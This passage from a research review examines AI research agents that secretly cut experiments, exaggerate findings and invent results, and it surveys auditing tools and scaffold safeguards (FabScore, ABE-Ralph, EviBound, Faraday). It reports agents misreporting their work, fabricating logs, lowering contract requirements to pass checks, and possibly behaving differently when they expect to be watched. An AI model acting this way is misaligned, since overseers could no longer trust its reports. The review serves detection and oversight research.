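The 68% figure is based on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test. Its labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 runs. Unused evidence was most common in the routine workflows (82%), where agents performed best, so it was often harmless. The analysis covered only ReAct runs, so it can't show whether the scaffold affects this behaviour.

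In a separate set of 773 runs covering both scaffolds, each annotated by a human expert, most behaviours varied more between models than between scaffolds. The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with routine workflows, but on harder problems the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

The 800-run audit allows another comparison, because six of its models used the same scaffold.

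| Fault | Lowest rate in Claude Code | Highest rate in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated findings | 72% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2) | 86% (Opus 4.8) |
| Premature termination | 6% (Sonnet 5) | 23% (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Invented results | 3% (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5) | 36% (Qwen3.7-Max) |

The twelvefold difference in invented results must come mostly from the models, since the scaffold and tasks were the same. The cause of the exaggeration is less clear. It may be a trained habit the models share, but it could also come from their shared prompt or from the requirement that the judge find writing faults in every report.

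Scaffolds affect when an agent stops, as PaperBench's second scaffold showed. Improving an agent's judgment by changing its scaffold seems harder. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign their scaffold to prevent the failures they had seen. It made broad changes based on a single observation, and none seemed to solve the main problems.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

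One useful test would compare an agent's report with the private reasoning that current models often write out before they act. If the agent notes in its reasoning that an ablation crashed and then plans to report a success, a mistake is no longer a plausible explanation. Finding no such plan would prove less, because the written reasoning may leave out whatever led the model to make the claim.

Researchers could also question the agent after it submits. In the image classifier example, the agent reported five seeds but the logs show one, so they could ask how many it ran. If it answers "one", it had access to the truth and failed to use it while writing. If it answers "five", the cut is probably no longer in its working memory. A correct answer still wouldn't prove intent to deceive, since the agent might have looked up the number only when asked.

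Fei and colleagues didn't compare faults with the budget remaining, so they can't rule out that tight limits caused some of the early stops. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same task with enough compute for a quarter of the plan, all of it, or four times as much. If a shortage of compute causes unreported cuts, they should become rare once the agent has enough for the full plan, while a habit of overclaiming would persist.

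Another experiment could test whether agents make fewer false claims when they expect to be caught. After the agents finish their experiments but before they write, researchers would tell half of them that someone will compare the report with the files. If that half made fewer false claims, the agents might have been willing to deceive, or the warning might have made them check their work. To tell which, researchers would have to see whether the agents reopened their files or avoided false claims without looking anything up.

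Testing the explanations based on training requires control over how the model is trained. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same research tasks, grading one on its reports alone and the other on its reports and files. If the copy graded only on its reports learned to overclaim more, the reward would be the likely cause. A third copy could lose points for stopping with usable budget left, which would show whether agents can learn to manage a budget or just to spend it.

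## How can unreported changes be detected and prevented?

An auditor can often find an unreported change by comparing the agent's report with its plan and the files from its run. Researchers have automated parts of this comparison, with fairly good results. Prevention is harder because a scaffold has to stop harmful cuts while the experiment is running, without blocking sensible changes.

### Finding a missing seed

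In the image classifier example, the agent planned to train four variants with five seeds each. Suppose it ran only one seed per variant, but its report says that the new method wins across five seeds. The table shows what an auditor would find in each place. (As before, the details are invented.)

| Where the auditor looks | Photographs | Epochs | Seeds per variant | Trainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
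| Plan | 50,000 | 20 | 5 | 20 planned |
| Configuration file | 50,000 | 20 | 5 | Not recorded |
| Logs | 50,000 | 20 | 1 | 4 completed |
| Results file | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | 4 accuracies |
| Report | 50,000 | 20 | 5 | 20 claimed |

The plan, the configuration and the report agree, so an auditor who looked only at those would find nothing wrong. The configuration still lists five seeds because the agent stopped the program after the first seed and didn't edit the file. The logs show four completed training runs instead of 20. The compute usage also reveals the cut, since 20 training runs would have taken 40 GPU-hours and the experiment used 8.

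An auditor can compare the agent's plan with its logs to see what it cut, then check whether the report discloses the cuts. The auditor needs the plan as it stood before the first experiment. If the agent can edit the plan, it could change five seeds to one in both the plan and the report, and readers would never learn that it had intended to run more. A scaffold can prevent this by saving a copy of the original plan that the agent can't change.

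Logs can be misleading too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one agent generated its individual results by adding random variation to scores it had written into the program. An auditor has to read the code or repeat some of the training to catch that. Repeating two trainings chosen at random takes only 4 GPU-hours, much less than repeating all 20. If 16 of the 20 claimed trainings never happened, the sample would include at least one of them 97% of the time, but if the agent had made up a single result, the sample would include it only 10% of the time.

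### How much the files help

Fei and colleagues compared their two automated judges with human experts on 50 runs. They also measured how many of the faults that the experts had identified were found by each judge.

| | Transcript only | With the files |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of the experts' faults that the judge found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Precision: share of the judge's faults that the experts had marked | 70.2% | 85.4% |

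The judge with the files did better on both measures, though its detailed rubric may account for part of the gain. It still missed nearly one in five faults, and about one in seven of the faults it reported were ones the experts hadn't marked. After five rounds of labelling, the experts' agreement with each other reached 0.85 on the scale where 1 is perfect, while the judge's agreement with them was 0.75.

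These figures may somewhat overstate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers had refined their definitions of the faults on the same 50 runs. The judge may also have raised more false alarms across all 800 runs than the validation suggests. It recorded about 16 of the 45 possible patterns per run, while the published accuracy implies that the experts marked about 11 per run in the validation sample.

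Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah reached a similar conclusion in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, their audit of the AI scientist systems Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. They were looking for other faults, but found these much easier to detect with the logs and code than from the finished paper alone.

The simple model of a 92-step run gives an idea of how much such a judge could help. An agent that repaired half of its errors had a 40% chance of a sound run. If a judge caught 80.7% of the remaining errors and the agent fixed all the errors it caught, the chance would rise to 84%. But the judge in this study examined only finished runs, so a scaffold would have to run the judge earlier and make the agent act on its findings.

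### Checking a paper claim by claim

*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a narrower test, which checks a paper's results one by one against its code. It extracts each numerical result and figure label as a separate claim. A coding agent then reads and runs the relevant code and gives each claim one of six verdicts, which cover fabricated claims, claims the agent can reproduce and claims it can't verify.

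*FabScore* defines "fabrication" broadly, to include any mismatch between the method in the paper and the method in the code, or between the reported results and those the code produces. An honest bug can therefore count. The label "data fabrication" applies when the code uses different data from what the paper describes. If the image classifier report described 50,000 photographs but the code loaded 12,500, the claim would get this label even though the accuracy came from a real run.

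When people checked the tool's findings, its precision in detecting fabrications was 98.6%, so a flagged claim is almost always a real mismatch. But precision doesn't measure how many mismatches the tool misses, and a tool that flagged only the most obvious cases could also score highly.

The researchers applied the tool to 144 papers with code from several AI research systems and from Agents4Science, the conference for AI-written papers. They classified 21.2% of all claims as fabricated. Over 70% of the AI-authored conference submissions contained at least one such claim, as did 59.3% of the accepted ones. AI reviewers missed over 85% of the fabrications that the tool detected. This comparison favours the tool because it leaves out any faults that reviewers found but the tool missed.

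A claim-by-claim check finds false statements but not omissions, so it would miss an ablation that the agent dropped and never mentioned.

### Fixing the experiment in advance

An agent can change an experiment to get past a technical problem, and one remedy is to decide beforehand what it may change. ABE-Ralph, the framework Yu and colleagues used for their 30 reproductions, does this with a contract, a structured file written before the agent starts coding.

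The contract specifies which parts of the method the program must contain, such as the decoder in a U-Net. It also sets rules for the procedure, including which datasets to use and the minimum number of training examples, and names the metrics and the results that would support the paper's claim. For example, the contract for the document search method DPR expects a score of 0.78 on one metric and accepts 0.73 to 0.80. DPR must also beat an older search method on every main metric.

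Yu and colleagues express the task as a search for the best program P:

maximise V(P(D), C), where P satisfies C and resources used ≤ R

D is the data, C is the contract and R is the budget. V is 1 if the program and its results pass every check, and 0 otherwise.

The framework then takes the agent through the experiment in stages:

1. The agent reads the contract and looks for the real dataset. The framework blocks it from creating synthetic data, and in strict mode it ends the run if the real data aren't available.
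2. The agent looks for existing code from the original researchers or a verified copy, and writes a blueprint for its own program.
3. It tests the program on a few samples and then runs the full experiment.
4. It compares the results with the contract and writes a report.
5. If something is wrong, it can revise the code and run it again, up to a set number of times.

When the program crashes, the agent may make only the repairs that the contract allows. After a memory error, for example, it may process fewer images at once (a smaller "micro-batch"), but it may not shrink the images.

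However, a contract can't add computing time. In the image classifier example, a smaller micro-batch would solve a memory problem but wouldn't fit 40 GPU-hours of training into a 10-hour budget. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current agents can't negotiate their limits, so they either abandon the experiment or secretly cut it down. They suggest adding an agent that monitors the hardware and adjusts the workload before a limit is reached. A simpler safeguard would be to calculate the computing time before the run starts and, if it exceeds the budget, ask a person to approve a smaller experiment.

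### Do the three checks work?

After the run, ABE-Ralph checks the numbers, the logic and the structure of the code. The check on the numbers has two conditions. The new method must beat or lose to the baseline as it did in the original paper, and the reproduced score must be close to the original:

|reproduced score − original score| ÷ |original score| ≤ tolerance

Suppose a method originally scored 80% against a baseline's 76%, and the tolerance is 5%. A reproduction with scores of 78% and 75% would pass, because the method still beats the baseline and 78 is 2.5% below 80. If the baseline scored 79% instead, the reproduction would fail. The formula doesn't include the number of seeds, so a lucky single-seed result could pass.

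To find out how much each check contributes, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Average score out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 44.2 | |
| Without the check on numbers | 43.5 | −0.7 |
| Without the check on logic | 38.7 | −5.5 |
| Without the check on code structure | 42.6 | −1.6 |

They conclude that the logic check matters most for containing shortcuts. The experiment only weakly supports this, because they removed parts of the agent's instructions rather than just the final checks. To remove the logic check, they took out the instructions to audit the work and look for the root causes of problems, which would also help the agent fix ordinary bugs. In the version without the code check, the agent skipped the search for existing code.

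The score also doesn't measure honesty. It combines how well the agent organised its code (20%), how reliably the code ran (25%), how rigorous the evaluation was (25%) and how complete the experiment was (30%). An agent could lose points for an incomplete experiment even if it disclosed that the experiment was incomplete.

There is also a gap between the checks described in the main text and the pseudocode in the appendix:

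| Check | Main text | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Compares the results with the original paper | Looks for entries for each dataset and the new method, without comparing the values |
| Logic | Compares the code, logs and hypotheses | A language model reads the paper's main claims and the agent's report |
| Code structure | Compares the program's structure with the original algorithm | Looks for required components in the main program file |

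The pseudocode may simplify the real program. But if it is accurate, the logic check would often miss an unreported cut, because the model reads a report that doesn't mention the cut. The code check could also pass a required component that is in the file but never used. The printed contract for DPR doesn't list any required components, so the code check would have had no components to test for.

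Yu and colleagues also compared ABE-Ralph with Claude Code, which they gave instructions equivalent to the contract but not ABE-Ralph's stages and checks. Claude Code scored 51.0 overall, and ABE-Ralph scored 58.8. Claude Code scored 78 for how closely its work matched the original method, and ABE-Ralph scored 90. Enforcing the rules may therefore help more than just stating them, although 17 of the 30 runs under ABE-Ralph still had faults.

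### No evidence, no claim

A scaffold can also block a claim unless the agent provides evidence for it. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with two gates. Before the run, the approval gate checks a contract that lists the metrics and files the agent must produce, along with an identifier for the run. Three agents must each approve the contract with a confidence of at least 0.7.

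After the run, the verification gate looks up the identifier in MLflow, a program for recording experiments. It checks that the run exists and has finished, and that all the required files are there. If the contract specifies a range for a metric, the gate also checks that the metric falls within it. When a check fails, the system sends the work back to the stage that needs fixing, with at most two retries per stage.

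Chen tested three versions on eight small tasks, most of them in machine learning, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Version | Tasks with verified evidence | Published rate of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to review its own work, but no gates | 0 of 8 | 100% |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 (the paper's tables disagree) | 25% |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | 0% |

The full system took 26 minutes for all eight tasks, compared with 24 minutes without the gates. The gates are well worth the extra two minutes if they eliminate false claims, but the published rates overstate the improvement.

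Agents without gates didn't have to record their runs in MLflow. A claim with no record there counted as false, even if the agent had done the work. The 0 of 8 figure therefore shows that the agents didn't produce the evidence this check required, which is less serious than inventing eight results.

The 25% comes from two tasks in which the verification gate correctly kept the claim out of the report. The paper defines a false claim as one that the system marks as verified although the evidence is missing, so neither task should count. In these tasks, the approval gate saved computing time by catching the problem before the run.

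One of the two tasks shows a weakness of such contracts. The agent had promised eight metrics, but its program recorded only five. In the version with both gates, the approval gate detected that the training program didn't implement the other three. The agent then removed them from the contract, and the smaller experiment passed. The change may have been reasonable, but the system fixed the mismatch by lowering the requirement. Unless the final report mentions the original eight metrics, a reader won't know that the agent dropped three of them.

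Chen ran each task once per version and argues that repetition is unnecessary because a record either exists or doesn't. This is true of the record, but an agent can behave differently on each attempt. With no false claims in eight tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 37%.

The verification gate also checks each run separately, and Chen lists comparisons across runs as outside the system's scope. In the image classifier example, a single finished training could pass unless the contract required all 20. The gate might not detect a smaller dataset either, since training on 12,500 photographs finishes normally and produces the same kinds of files.

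A stricter scaffold could require evidence for every number in the report. The claim about five seeds would need links to 20 completed training runs, and the average accuracy would need a link to the program that calculated it. If the agent had completed only four runs, it couldn't supply the other 16 links. Someone would still have to check that the linked experiments support the conclusion, because a comparison can be unfair even when all the files are genuine.

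### Training a model to make better cuts

Besides restricting an agent from outside with contracts and gates, researchers can train it to choose smaller experiments that still test the original claim. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way, the 27-billion-parameter Faraday. Faraday decides what to investigate and how to fit it into the budget, and it directs a much larger coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, which writes most of the code.

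The researchers created 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an agent has to recreate one figure from a paper without seeing the original. It has one hour and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor, far less than many of the original experiments needed. The researchers instruct the agent to run the most faithful smaller version if the full experiment won't fit, so the agent has to decide what it can safely cut.

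A second copy of Codex judges each attempt, with access to the code, the full record of the run and the original figure. It scores how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its budget, and whether it acted with integrity. Faraday has no access to the rubric. During training, it made eight attempts at each task and learned from the judge's scores. A polished figure couldn't earn a high score if the judge detected that the experiment behind it was wrong.

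The best examples involve the kinds of cuts that agents often leave unreported. One figure shows how more training data improves a model that predicts forces between atoms. Faraday repeated the experiment five times for each amount of data and reported the spread, while Codex, in its best attempt, used one seed per amount and reported no uncertainty. Codex also claimed to test the model at a higher temperature than it had been trained on, but its program did not take temperature as an input.

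In another task, a network had to learn to produce regular pulses, but training failed at first. Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand to produce the right pattern. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. The researchers chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead, so they show Faraday at its best rather than how it usually behaves.

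Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which came from its training set. On new tasks from other sciences, it beat both on 60%, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's. The researchers also had Claude rewrite Codex's instructions 24 times to improve it, but this made little difference, so training helped more than rewriting instructions, at least on these tasks.

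Falck and colleagues say that Faraday scales experiments down while staying faithful to the paper's scope. Its advantage came from more thorough experiments, better support for the paper's claims and closer visual matches, but it only equalled Claude on scientific integrity. The study is therefore better evidence that training can improve an agent's choice of experiment than that it makes the agent more honest.

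These results also depend on a judge that agreed only weakly with people. Its rankings of the same attempts had a correlation of 0.19 with experts' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If there were no ties, the judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. Two experts agreed on about 65% of pairs. The researchers had chosen tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one, so agreement might be better on ordinary tasks.

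In a separate test, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. The researchers say this test can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average, because they selected cases in which the judge had already given Faraday a large lead. They also asked researchers who wrote four of the original papers for feedback. The feedback included praise for Faraday's work and criticism of its simplifications, including that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

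### When the plan has to change

A contract is easiest to write for an experiment that someone has already done. Yu and colleagues could take the expected results and the necessary components from published papers. In open-ended research, nobody knows the right result, and the agent may discover halfway through that its plan doesn't make sense.

ABE-Ralph has a second mode for such tasks, in which the contract sets limits on the search instead of describing a particular experiment. An outside program scores the agent's solution, and the pseudocode skips the check on code structure. The framework matched or beat the best known result on five of 23 scientific problems. This mode works only for research questions with a fixed metric that a program can measure.

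Even the framework's ordinary retry rule would be risky in new research. The pseudocode stops revising the experiment once the agent reports that the results support the hypothesis. That makes sense for a classic method that probably works, but with an untested method it would let the agent keep trying until it got a favourable result. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, an initial attempt and three independent retries would produce at least one about 19% of the time.

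An open-ended project needs a plan that the agent can change openly. The agent could write its own contract before the first experiment and record every later amendment. In the image classifier example, an amendment might state that the agent reduced the number of seeds from five to one because the budget covered only five of the 20 training runs. It would also state whether the agent had already seen any results, because dropping seeds after seeing an unfavourable result can bias the conclusion.

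The scaffold could then print every amendment in the final report, so disclosure wouldn't depend on the agent's memory or summary of the work. Instructions alone may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to explain any step they skipped, but it isn't clear how many agents did so.

An agent that writes its own contract can also make it too easy to fulfill. A plan to run one seed and no ablations would be simple to carry out and report honestly, but it would provide little evidence. Someone has to judge whether the plan can answer the research question, preferably before the agent uses its budget.

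Rules that are too strict can block useful work or make an agent do unnecessary work. In the EviBound test, the approval gate blocked a task because its contract contained placeholder values. One of Chen's tables lists the same task as verified in the version without that gate. The two attempts may have differed, but the gate may also have stopped work that the agent could have completed. A fixed rule about seeds could be wasteful if it made an agent repeat an ablation five times after finding a bug in the whole method.

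Automated judges would also block too many reports if a scaffold treated every finding as final. If a judge with the precision Fei and colleagues measured reported ten faults in a run, one or two would be false alarms on average, and nearly every report might have to wait while the agent dealt with them. It makes more sense to block a report automatically only for things a program can count, such as missing seeds or unfinished training runs, and to send less certain findings to a person.

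The ABE-Ralph, EviBound and Faraday studies each chose the tasks and scoring for their own system. None of the three compares how many undisclosed cuts reach the final report with and without its safeguard. To measure that, an independent group could give the same agent the same experiments under both conditions, then have auditors count the undisclosed cuts without knowing which version produced each report.
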